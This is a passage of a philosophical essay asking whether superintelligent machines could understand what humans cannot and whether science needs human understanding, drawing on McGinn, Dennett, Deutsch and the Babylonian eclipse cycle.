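# Whether superintelligent machines will understand what humans cannot, and whether science needs human understanding

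## What understanding is, and the two questions

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. If people build one, they will have to decide what to make of its discoveries, which they may not be able to follow. The first question is whether a superintelligence would understand parts of the world that no human can ever understand. The second is whether science still advances when its results are correct and useful but no human understands them. In both questions, to understand, or comprehend, something is to grasp why it is so. Someone who understands it can explain it, predict what will happen in new cases, and spot errors in what others say about it.

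Both questions are now practical. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its internal models had produced. Many came with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that a mathematician who checks such a proof line by line may learn that the result holds without learning why.

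An answer to one of the two questions does not settle the other. Even if some truths are forever beyond human understanding, science might lose nothing, because those truths might be remote from anything people investigate, or because correct results might be all that science needs. Science could also suffer even if people could, given time, understand everything a machine finds. Heidari and Mohseni argue that if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of checked findings that anyone understands will fall. Researchers would then be building on results they can neither explain nor correct.

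### Knowledge and understanding

If a reliable doctor tells a patient that a drug will lower her blood pressure, and she believes him, she knows that the drug works, even if she has no idea why. Philosophers call this way of learning testimony. Testimony can pass on knowledge, because knowing something means holding a truth on good grounds, and trust in a reliable source is a good ground. It is much less clear whether testimony can pass on understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes an example from Duncan Pritchard in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Pritchard says that she knows the cause, but that one would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the pull makes the water rise and fall.

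Alison Hills explains the difference by arguing that understanding is an ability, and that abilities are hard to pass on by word of mouth. In her moral example, someone may accept on a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet only dimly grasp how the second claim supports the first. He lacks what Hills calls "cognitive control", the ability to work with the two claims and draw further conclusions from how they connect.

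Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding often passes between people more easily than Hills allows. When a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", her listeners understand at once why she is late. On Grimm's view, they need only have the right concepts already. The disagreement bears on the first question. If Hills is right, a superintelligence could not simply pass on its understanding, because even a clever and willing listener would have to build up the ability herself. On Grimm's view, the only obstacle is missing background, and the question becomes whether people can always acquire it.

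Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt also tie understanding to what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Elgin writes in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that a person understands a topic when she holds a connected network of commitments about it that rests on fact, responds to evidence and lets her draw non-trivial conclusions. Elgin does not require every commitment to be true. Idealised models, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", can also provide understanding. If so, a person might understand a machine's discovery through a simplified picture of it, much as students start learning about gases by treating molecules as if they had no size.

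De Regt's account, restated in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), is more exact. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed vessel will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much. Passing this test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and other tests may suit sciences that have few mathematical theories. Whether a theory passes depends on the scientists' skills as much as on the theory, so it may be intelligible to one community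 but not to another.

The criteria may be too loose. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that a just-so story, made up afterwards to fit the facts, seems able to meet them. One safeguard is to ask what would have happened if things had been different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats correct answers to such questions as a key sign of scientific understanding. A story made to fit one case will usually give either no answer or a wrong answer about other cases.

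Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes a special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. A driver, for example, knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities needed for understanding are the ones scientists use whenever they test explanations and reject the bad ones. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, understanding is closer to knowledge than Hills thinks, though the patient still lacks something that a pharmacologist has. There is less dispute about the value of testing whether someone understands. De Regt separates real understanding from the feeling of it, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter stays up when they do not.

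### The Babylonian eclipse cycle

By about the middle of the first millennium BC, Babylonian astronomers had noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. A lunar month is the time from one new moon to the next. Edmond Halley later named this cycle the Saros. The basic method was to count forward 223 months from one eclipse and expect another.

The astronomers could also identify every month in the cycle when an eclipse was possible. Caeno's *A Saros Mystery* gives the scheme, which has 38 such months. Of these, 33 come six months after the previous one and five come five months after it (33 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 223). With a table like this, an astronomer could rule out the other 185 months and list the possible eclipse months many years ahead. This was knowledge by any reasonable standard, because it rested on long records and was mostly right.

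The table gave only possibilities, though. According to UNLV's *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*, a lunar eclipse could happen as forecast but be invisible to the Babylonians because the moon was below their horizon. The cycle lasts about eight hours more than a whole number of days. The Earth makes a third of a turn in those eight hours, so the next eclipse in the series is best seen from a different part of the globe. Babylonian astronomers probably also used a triple cycle, which is close to a whole number of days and so brings the eclipse back to roughly the same region. They probably did not know why tripling helped, since the reason involves longitude and a round Earth.

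An astronomer who had only the table could not have explained why the number was 223 or why five of the gaps were short. *Studies in Babylonian Lunar Theory* describes the method as mathematically little more than the recognition of simple periodicities, perhaps with some empirical adjustment. Later Babylonian astronomers used numerical schemes to track more of the moon's motions and to calculate the size and direction of eclipses as well as their dates, but they still had no theory of bodies moving in orbits.

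Orbital theory explains why some gaps between eclipses are short. The moon's path across the sky is tilted about five degrees from the sun's apparent path, and the two paths cross at two points, called nodes. An eclipse can happen only if the moon is new or full while the sun is near a node. The sun reaches a node about every 173.3 days, but six lunar months take about 177.2 days. Each six-month gap between eclipses therefore moves the new or full moon nearly four days later relative to the sun's arrival at a node. This delay builds up over several six-month gaps until a five-month gap cancels it.

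The same figures explain the cycle as a whole. The sun makes 38 node passages in about 6,585.8 days, and 223 lunar months last about 6,585.3. The rule works because these two unrelated periods happen to be almost equal. The small difference makes the alignment drift a little with each repetition, so every series of eclipses at 223-month intervals ends after some centuries. An astronomer who knows the theory can predict when the forecasts will begin to fail, while one who has only the table would find out when it happened.

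She can also answer what-if questions. If the moon's path did not tilt, there would be an eclipse at every new moon and every full moon. If the moon were much farther away, it would never cover the sun completely. She can apply the same geometry to eclipses of Jupiter's moons, for which no Babylonian record exists. So the theory added an explanation, a way to handle new cases and a warning of where the rule breaks down. It would have added little for a Babylonian who only wanted to know which months might bring an eclipse, which is one reason the second question is hard.

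### Superintelligence and its three forms

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which would surpass human intellectual activity and help design still more capable machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as cognitive performance that greatly exceeds that of humans across the board. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds whose combined work far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, somewhat as people think better than chimpanzees.

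Of the three forms of superintelligence, only the one that thinks better clearly raises the first question. A machine that does a century of human thinking in an afternoon has done what a person could have done in a century, with concepts that people have. The result might be too long for anyone to read, but the obstacle would be a shortage of time. Much the same is true of a million minds of human quality, each contributing a piece that some human could grasp. A mind of higher quality might use concepts that people cannot form, and then more time and more helpers would make no difference. All three forms raise the second question, because speed or numbers alone could produce correct results far faster than anyone understands them.

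### Four degrees of the gap

A machine's result can be beyond people in different ways. The mildest is that they cannot find it themselves. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that computer programs from Krenn's group have designed physics experiments that no human physicist could find, including, in 2017, a new way to entangle photons. Physicists usually need weeks to work out why such a design succeeds, but when they manage it, they understand the design fully.

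Sometimes humans cannot follow a result even after a machine has found it. Chess engines are a familiar example. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) notes that an engine's processing is spread over millions of parameters that do not match the concepts human players use. A grandmaster can see that the engine's move won the game but may be unable to explain why it was right.

Not understanding a result is worse if humans cannot check it either. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s that four colours are enough for any map, they relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. That was a mild form of the problem, because mathematicians could still understand the program and the strategy behind it. A severe form would be a machine's forecast of how a policy will turn out in two hundred years, if the machine gave no reasons and nobody could test the forecast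 in the meantime.

In the most extreme case, humans cannot grasp what the result means. Pierucci and colleagues argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They present this as a possibility to test by experiment and do not claim to have a confirmed case. They also note that researchers could locate such a distinction inside a model, switch it on and off and measure the effect on behaviour without being able to say what it represents. The degrees therefore do not form a strict order, since people may be able to test some of the effects of something whose meaning they cannot grasp.

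### One person, a community, and time

A group can understand something even when no single member grasps all of it. Few physicists can derive the results that their own instruments rely on, as Heidari and Mohseni note, yet nobody concludes that physicists as a community do not understand their instruments. Someone in the community can do the derivation, and the others can question that person. But Heidari and Mohseni, following the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, hold that talk of a group's understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore ask that the understanding lie with human members, and that the community as a whole be able to check and contest the claims. A few hundred specialists may be able to understand a result by dividing it up, even if no individual reader can follow all of it. So one very good mathematician's failure to follow a proof is weak evidence that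 people in general cannot understand it.

Not yet understanding something also differs from never being able to understand it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, warns that hypotheses and theories from AI may become increasingly hard for humans to evaluate or even comprehend. The warning would apply whether the difficulty lasted ten years or forever, and the people living through it might be unable to tell which. A Babylonian astronomer could not have known that a schoolchild would one day be able to follow the reason for the 223-month eclipse cycle. A long run of failures is compatible with either possibility, so showing that humans could never understand something requires an argument about what human minds can do.

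## Whether human minds have fixed limits

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He held that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that human minds cannot form a concept of it. *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* introduced the idea of cognitive closure to state this exactly. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of P or to an understanding of T.

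The definition applies to types of mind, not to individuals, and what is closed to one type may be open to another. McGinn expects some things closed to a rat to be open to a monkey, and some things closed to a monkey to be open to people. Closure to a property is no evidence against the property's existence. People cannot see most of the electromagnetic spectrum, but the invisible parts are as real as visible light.

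In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry, two of McGinn's critics, set out three conditions for a claim of cognitive closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Nobody can observe what is beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this is not cognitive closure, because an alien in our position with a far better brain could not observe it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out a mere lack of time, money or interest. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at a true theory of the property in question.

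Other philosophers held similar views before McGinn. Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people could solve even if they have not yet, from mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. He has suggested that free will is a mystery. Jerry Fodor called such limits "epistemic boundedness". In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he reasoned that if a mind's built-in structure restricts the concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it cannot think, and the true theory of something may be one of them.

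In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that reality could contain things that people can never conceive. He imagines people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could know a good deal about the world but could not understand general relativity, which would still be true if everyone were like them. Nagel then imagines beings who are as far above ordinary adults as adults are above these people. Such beings would understand things that we cannot, and those things would still be there if the beings had never existed. This is a good argument against the view that reality must fit human concepts, but it leaves open whether reality does contain anything beyond them.

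### The comparison with other animals

The usual reason for thinking that human minds really are limited in this way is that other animals' minds are. The argument has four steps:

1. Every other animal has limits on what it can understand, and it cannot notice them.
2. The human mind is an evolved organ too.
3. So the human mind probably has limits that people cannot notice.
4. A mind of a different build need not share those limits.

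If all four are true, a superintelligence could understand things that no person ever will.

Hardly anyone disputes that other animals' minds have fixed limits. McGinn's example is that a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. Chomsky's is that a mouse will never learn its way through a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers. The mouse may notice that it keeps going wrong, but it cannot tell that it lacks the concept of a prime number.

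The human mind evolved, but the problems it evolved to solve do not set its limits. Pessimists doubt that we can discover the deep structure of the universe, because the brain evolved to handle the problems our ancestors faced and this was not one of them. But building nuclear reactors was not one of them either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that more or less the same genes produced the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that invented reactors.

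McGinn's own historical example supports this. He says it would be dogmatic to claim that today's humans can know everything, and asks the reader to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnon man. But the Cro-Magnons were anatomically modern humans. A Cro-Magnon child brought up today could probably learn physics about as well as anyone else. Anyone who judged the species by what it understood 30,000 years ago would have set its limits much too low.

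Chomsky offers a better reason to expect limits. He argues that a mind with no built-in structure could achieve nothing, because a mind's particular abilities come from its structure. Whatever makes some things easy for people to learn is likely to make others hard or impossible. There are probably some limits, then, but the argument doesn't establish where they fall, and they might rule out only ways of thinking that no true theory requires.

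The weakest step in the argument is the inference from other animals to people. It generalises from many species, but none of them has science or a language that can express an unlimited number of new ideas. An observer who knew every species except ours would have predicted that we could not understand eclipses. People are already an exception in what they can understand, so other animals' limits are a poor guide to ours. David Deutsch goes further and holds that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation.

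The comparison still has some force, because it shows that minds with hard limits are common and that their owners may not notice them. McGinn also makes a more modest point that does not depend on how many species have such limits. The human mind must work on some principles, he argues, and anyone who claims that those principles are good enough for every problem needs to argue for it.

### Understanding a question and understanding its answer

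Daniel Dennett (1991) raises another objection to the comparison in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's collected essays. He agrees that some phenomena may forever defy human understanding, but disputes McGinn's reasons. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either, so it is not even baffled. People understand the questions about consciousness quite well, and McGinn's book is full of them. Dennett therefore asks McGinn for a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

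In his 1989 paper, McGinn gives the imaginary example of a mind of the kind David Hume thought people had, whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could see ice melt and water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It would always be puzzled by things our physics explains. McGinn adds that children are often in a similar position for a while.

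The example shows that the combination is possible, but it does not meet Dennett's challenge, because nobody has ever found a mind like this, and children grow up. McGinn takes the idea from John Locke, who thought people could never have a true science of matter because their ideas of it were tied to their senses. McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

Dennett also argues from language. Chomsky and Fodor have both stressed that people can parse, and presumably understand, an unlimited number of sentences. If so, Dennett asks, why could they not understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness? But a reader can parse a sentence about "sheaf cohomology" without knowing what it means. She could learn the term, but the two sides disagree about whether people can learn every term.

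Part of McGinn's case about consciousness does not depend on animals' intelligence. If people had the full theory of how brains produce experience, he says, it would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. Anyone who understood the theory would seem to grasp what that experience is like. But McGinn thinks that nobody can form the concept of a kind of experience they have never had, just as a man born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red. Dennett replies that McGinn assumes this without argument.

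The best defense of closure against Dennett accepts his point that a monkey, being closed to electrons, cannot even ask about them. If people were as completely closed to something, they could not ask about it either, so it would be missing from a list of all the questions people can ask. Answering every question on that list would not show that the list was complete. Dennett's reply therefore weakens the claim that consciousness is closed to us, since we can ask about consciousness, but it does little against the general claim that something is closed to us.

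Someone who relies on this defence can never give an example from the closed part of reality, or say whether that part is vast or trivial, or whether it affects anything people care about. The general claim may well be true, but in this form no observation people could make unaided would count against it.

### Minds with tools

Dennett also points out that nobody has ever done science with the brain alone. Without aids, people could probably not do long division, let alone calculus, so they do part of the work on paper. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) likewise argues that the pessimists mistake the limits of the unassisted mind for the limits of a mind with instruments, writing and mathematics. Vlerick also argues that they confuse limits on how people represent things with limits on which things people can represent. For example, we cannot picture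 a seven-dimensional space, but we can do geometry in it.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that people can combine their tools in endless ways. A telescope gives an astronomer observations, algebra lets her relate them, a computer works out the consequences, and colleagues find her mistakes. *The end of science?* therefore puts the burden on pessimists to show, for each alleged mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring people any closer to a solution.

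Nobody could meet that demand, since nobody can survey every device that people might invent. But an endless supply of combinations does not guarantee that one of them will work, just as the even numbers go on forever without including an odd one. If every device has to deliver its results in a form that a human brain can take in, the brain's limits may affect all the combinations. Boudry and his co-authors have shown that a limit on the unaided brain does not by itself limit human science, but they have not shown that human science has no limit.

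It also matters what counts as a tool. A person doing long division with pencil and paper understands why each step is right, and the paper only saves her from having to remember the figures. A superintelligence is very different because it could do the understanding itself. If we count it among the devices that extend human minds, we can easily say that people can understand anything it discovers, but we may mean only that the machine understands it. The extension matters only if people come to understand the discovery themselves.

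Vlerick and Boudry (2017) raise a related difficulty by distinguishing having a true theory from grasping it psychologically. People can grasp a false theory, as many once grasped the theory that the sun goes round the earth, and they may have a true theory without being able to grasp it. Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can make intuitive sense of this, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's evidence is all about bafflement, so it suggests at most that we could not grasp the true theory of consciousness and leaves open whether science could arrive at it.

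Vlerick and Boudry are right that bafflement is weak evidence. A physicist who can use quantum theory to explain results, predict new ones and catch a student's mistakes understands a great deal, even if the theory baffles her. But suppose a machine printed the true theory of consciousness and no person could use it for anything. Humanity would have the theory but might still be closed to it by McGinn's definition, because the definition requires an understanding of the theory. Vlerick and Boudry had in mind theories that scientists had worked out themselves, and anyone who works out a theory can usually do something with it. People who got a theory from a machine might not be able to use it at all. Vlerick and Boudry do not claim to have ruled out closure, and they say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument for it fails.

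### The record of earlier claims

People have often wrongly declared things to be beyond explanation. Many scientists and philosophers once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for living things, a view called vitalism. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle" beyond physical forces. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Kelvin as an example of the common mistake of treating what is mysterious today as inherently mysterious.

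They also give a reason for optimism that does not depend on past successes. Fire burns in many places and in much the same way each time, which even in ancient times was a clue that some regular process lay behind it. Nobody can predict which ember will fly off a log first, but people did come to understand combustion. Something that happens repeatedly probably has an explanation simpler than a list of every occurrence. This makes it likely that there is something to understand, but the further claim that a human could understand it has to rest on the record of past successes.

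That record is less impressive than it looks. A later scientist can disprove a claim that something is beyond explanation by explaining it, but if the claim is right, the question just stays open. The settled cases will therefore all be mistaken claims, however many of the others were right. The record is also limited to questions that people were able to ask. It gives us reason to distrust anyone who says that a particular puzzle will never be solved, but very little evidence about things that have never puzzled anyone.

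In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor argued that life may also be a poor guide to consciousness. Being alive means being able to do certain things, such as eat, heal and reproduce, so a biologist can say what a theory of life must explain without mentioning life. But it is not clear that consciousness gives anyone an ability they would otherwise lack. Fodor could not see how to solve the problem because he could not see how to begin. Still, he did not think the matter settled. He wrote that pessimists generalise from a long run of failure, while optimists point to problems that seemed hopeless until somebody had a good idea. McGinn himself calls the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but not conclusive.

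Fodor also doubted that it helps to say, as McGinn does, that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans cannot grasp. He thought our only notion of explanation is explanation for us, so he could not see how an explanation that only God understands differs from no explanation at all. A superintelligence would give the difference some meaning. If a machine could use the explanation to make correct predictions and produce effects that nobody else could produce, people would have evidence that the explanation existed, even if they could not follow it.

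### Wolpert on what people cannot imagine

David Wolpert (2022), a physicist who works on the theory of computation, considers the things people have no questions about. His essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* is largely a series of twelve questions, and readers can easily think he is claiming more than he does.

Wolpert argues that human thought has severe limits. Part of his argument generalises from all other species, which has the weakness already described. The rest concerns language. Dennett calls language the greatest of the technologies that extend the mind, and Boudry and his co-authors argue that such technologies carry people past their natural limits. Wolpert agrees that language is probably our most important mental aid, but he thinks it is very limited and that our minds remain limited even with its help.

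Wolpert then turns to mathematics. Every proof, equation and sentence that people have written is a finite string of symbols. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the form that human language happens to take were also adequate to describe all of reality. He leaves open whether it is, and he does not identify any truth that finite strings fail to capture.

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions and has no notion of what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding the world might require something as basic as questions and answers that we are just as unable to conceive. If so, our ability to ask questions, which Dennett thinks sets us apart from the monkey, would not free us from limits on what we can understand. This is a real possibility, but nobody could have ordinary evidence for it, and Wolpert offers only what he calls a partial, "sideways"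 answer to the question in his title. He also raises the idea of asking our AI successors.

Superintelligent machines might not be much better placed than we are to understand reality. A digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols, however many it can store and however fast it can process them. If finite strings cannot capture some part of reality, neither we nor a superintelligence running on such a computer could understand that part. Wolpert's argument about mathematics, if correct, is a reason to think that reality exceeds both kinds of mind, but not that a machine's mind would reach further than ours.

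### What a superintelligence could show

The last step in the comparison with animals is that a differently built mind need not share our limits. This is very plausible, since a machine can hold far more in mind at once than a person can, and evolution did not shape it for life on the savannah. But a mind can have different limits without having fewer, and a system that learned most of its concepts from human writing may also have picked up some of the writers' limits. The first question is whether a machine would in fact understand something that people cannot understand, and some observations would bear on this.

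Suppose a machine predicts the behavior of some class of materials far better than any human theory does. When asked why its predictions succeed, it gives an explanation that no scientist can follow, even after years of trying. The machine may have understood something that humans cannot. It may instead have explained badly something that humans could understand, or its explanation may be wrong.

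Scientists could test the last possibility without following the explanation. They would need more than good predictions, which the Babylonian eclipse table also gave. They could ask the machine in advance where its predictions will begin to fail, and what would happen under conditions nobody has tried. They could also slip errors into a copy of the explanation and see whether the machine finds them. A machine that passed many tests like these would very probably understand something about the materials. If it failed, no special reason would be needed for why people could not follow its explanation.

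One way to test whether the machine is a bad teacher is to give its explanation to a second machine of a different design, with no access to the first one's data. If the second machine learns to make the predictions from the explanation alone, then the explanation contains what a learner needs, and the problem is with the human pupils. Another test is whether the first machine can teach people other subjects that are equally new and take equally long to explain. If it succeeds with almost all of them, and everyone fails to learn the same few ideas, that is better evidence of closure than random failures would be. Experiments in teaching people concepts taken from machines have already begun.

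Changing the teacher would help too, though how much depends on how different the teachers are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people cannot learn the theory, and that if they can, any given machine has an even chance of teaching it successfully. Five machines then try and all fail. If their failures are independent, all five would fail to teach a learnable theory only once in 32 times, so her estimate should rise from 10 per cent to about 78 per cent. If the machines were all trained in the same way and share the same weaknesses in teaching, five failures are little more evidence than one, and her estimate should rise only to about 18 per cent. The starting figures are invented, but the gap between the results is a good reason to want teachers of many kinds.

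Even if every teacher failed to explain the machine's theory of the materials to people, that might not show that the materials are beyond human understanding. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, discusses the idea of alien scientists whose representations of the world would be unintelligible to us. He argues that this would close off some ways of representing the world, but not necessarily any part of the world itself. People might be unable to learn the machine's theory and still develop their own theory that explains the same behaviour. A strong case for closure would therefore also require that human scientists fail to find another explanation, preferably after the machine had told them where to look.

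The machine might tell people that a subject is beyond them. If it had been reliable about other things, its word would be some evidence, as a good doctor's is. But the claim covers everything human minds could ever do with any tools they might invent, and a machine could be excellent at physics and still be wrong about that. A test designed by the machine would be more convincing. Experimenters can test a mouse's limits in a prime-number maze without relying on the mouse's agreement. Similarly, a machine could set people a task with a rule that other machines learn at once but no person ever learns, however long they train and whatever help they have.

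Unlike the mouse, people in that position would understand the question of what the rule was, and they could watch the machines get it right. As far as anyone could tell, their case would be the real example that Dennett asked McGinn for. It would still not prove the claim of closure, and a single student who learned the rule would refute that claim.

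## Whether anything explicable can be explained to humans

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence might understand many things before we do, but we could eventually understand all of them too.

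Deutsch was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks Rees could mean one of two things. One is that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. The other is that some things would stay beyond us whatever equipment we added. Deutsch says the second view amounts to claiming that the world has no explanation, and is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

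### Universal computers

Computers were originally people who worked through long calculations by rote. In 1936 Alan Turing set out to describe exactly what such a person could do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a rote method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and give its result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it must require "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity".

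Turing described simple imaginary machines that each carry out one such method. He also described a universal machine that can do the work of any of the others by storing a description of that machine as a list of instructions and following them one by one. Similarly, a phone can add, play chess or edit photographs, depending on the program, whereas an adding machine can only add. Turing's thesis, which Alonzo Church reached independently in a different form, is that machines of this kind can carry out every rote method.

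A machine doesn't have to be very elaborate to be universal. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, points out that for a machine with effectively unlimited memory, designers soon reach a point where extra hardware no longer adds to the functions it can compute. A supercomputer is much faster than a phone, but with enough time and memory the phone could compute anything the supercomputer can.

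Deutsch then extended the idea to physics. His principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Quanta Magazine (2015) explains it by noting that a person multiplying on an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator, though very different, are both physical systems that obey the same laws. Deutsch regards the principle as a claim about nature that experiments could indirectly refute, like the conservation of energy. Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, so Deutsch designed a universal quantum computer that fits it better. It can do some tasks faster than Turing's machine, but it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers.

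A brain is a finite physical system too. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch concludes that machines with the abilities of human brains must be possible, because some program could reproduce whatever brains do. He admits that nobody was then close to knowing how brains produce those abilities.

### The argument from computation

The argument that machines cannot outgrow us in principle has five steps:

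1. Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A person with enough pencils, paper and time can carry out any computation.
3. So no mind can do anything that a person could not do in principle.
4. So a superintelligent machine differs from us only in speed and memory.
5. We can add speed and memory to ourselves.

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", because all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can think in the full sense that people do. Deutsch allows for differences in speed and memory, but says that technology can remove them.

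Deutsch argues in Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that if a machine's thinking relied on a special organ that we lack, a device could do that organ's job for us. Suppose that people need a certain part of the brain to feel love or have mathematical insights, and that someone is born without it. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would let that person feel love or have the insights.

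This is a good argument against one way in which machines might surpass us. If Deutsch's principle is true, a machine's understanding cannot come from computing things that neither we nor our tools could compute. But universal computation is not enough for explanation, since a phone is a universal computer apart from its limited memory and does not explain anything.

Deutsch distinguishes the two abilities. His claim that people are universal explainers is about the program that human brains run. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, and that any thinking being must do the same. He also says that nobody could prove from a thinking program's starting state what it will never think.

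The claim would explain why brains that evolved among campfires can do quantum theory. Deutsch thinks our ancestors had to guess at explanations to copy one another. A child learning to make fire has to work out why her elders cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. Once she can explain what other people do, she can try to explain other things. Little changed for hundreds of thousands of years after our ancestors gained this ability, which Deutsch blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas rather than on a lack of it.

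This history is plausible but speculative. It supports the view that the human ability to explain is very broad, but that ability could still have limits.

### The charge of supernaturalism

Deutsch's charge against Rees depends on what he thinks makes an explanation good. According to *Book Review*, a summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, a good explanation accounts for what we observe while being hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld is easy to vary, since a different god with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The orbital theory of eclipses is hard to vary because changing the tilt of the moon's path would make its forecasts wrong.

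To Deutsch, a realm that only superhumans can explain seems like the myth of Persephone. People could use it to account for any puzzle, and it would fit anything they observed. He says that if we are willing to believe in such a realm, we never needed to give up the myth.

He does accept that some things are impossible, if there is an argument for it. Mathematicians know that some propositions are undecidable, because they have a proof whose steps make sense. Even then, he told Patel, the limit may not be on understanding. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, physicists could not make some predictions, but they could still write the function down and study its properties.

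The charge is fair against someone who explains a particular puzzle just by saying that it is beyond us. It is much weaker against the general claim that some things are beyond us, since quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees cannot understand it. Deutsch would answer that we are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not. But then the charge depends on the claim that we are universal explainers, so it cannot also be a reason to believe that claim.

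### A calculation by hand

A hypothetical example makes it easier to judge the step from computing something to understanding it. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers set by its training. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 200 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 6,300 years for each token and about 630,000 years for an answer of 100 tokens.

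Suppose she lives long enough and makes no mistakes, and the answer explains the behaviour of a new material in terms that no scientist uses. She has now done everything the machine did, but only by multiplying and adding, without needing to know what the numbers stood for. She cannot explain the answer to anyone, and she would have to start another calculation to find out about a second material. If a slip had made the answer wrong but plausible, she could not have known.

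A person can carry out any computation because no step requires her to understand what it is for. Turing analyzed methods that need no insight, so his analysis gives no reason to think that someone who can carry out any machine's computations can also understand everything the machine understands.

The philosopher John Searle used a similar example to argue that no computer understands anything just by running a program. In his example, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him. The point about the hand calculation doesn't depend on such a strong conclusion. The person, paper and rules together may understand the material, but the person alone still doesn't, and the first question is about what people can understand.

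Deutsch could reply that he means the brain itself could run the program that does the understanding, not that a person could do the sums on paper. But he also told Patel he guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If so, ape brains could support an understanding of quantum theory, even though no ape can learn it. So even if a brain could run a program after enough rewiring, its owner might never be able to understand the same things by learning.

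Whether people can understand whatever a machine understands therefore depends almost entirely on the program human brains already run. That program, unlike an ape's, would have to be able to reach every explanation by learning, and the theory of computation does not support the claim that it can.

### Finite brains and external memory

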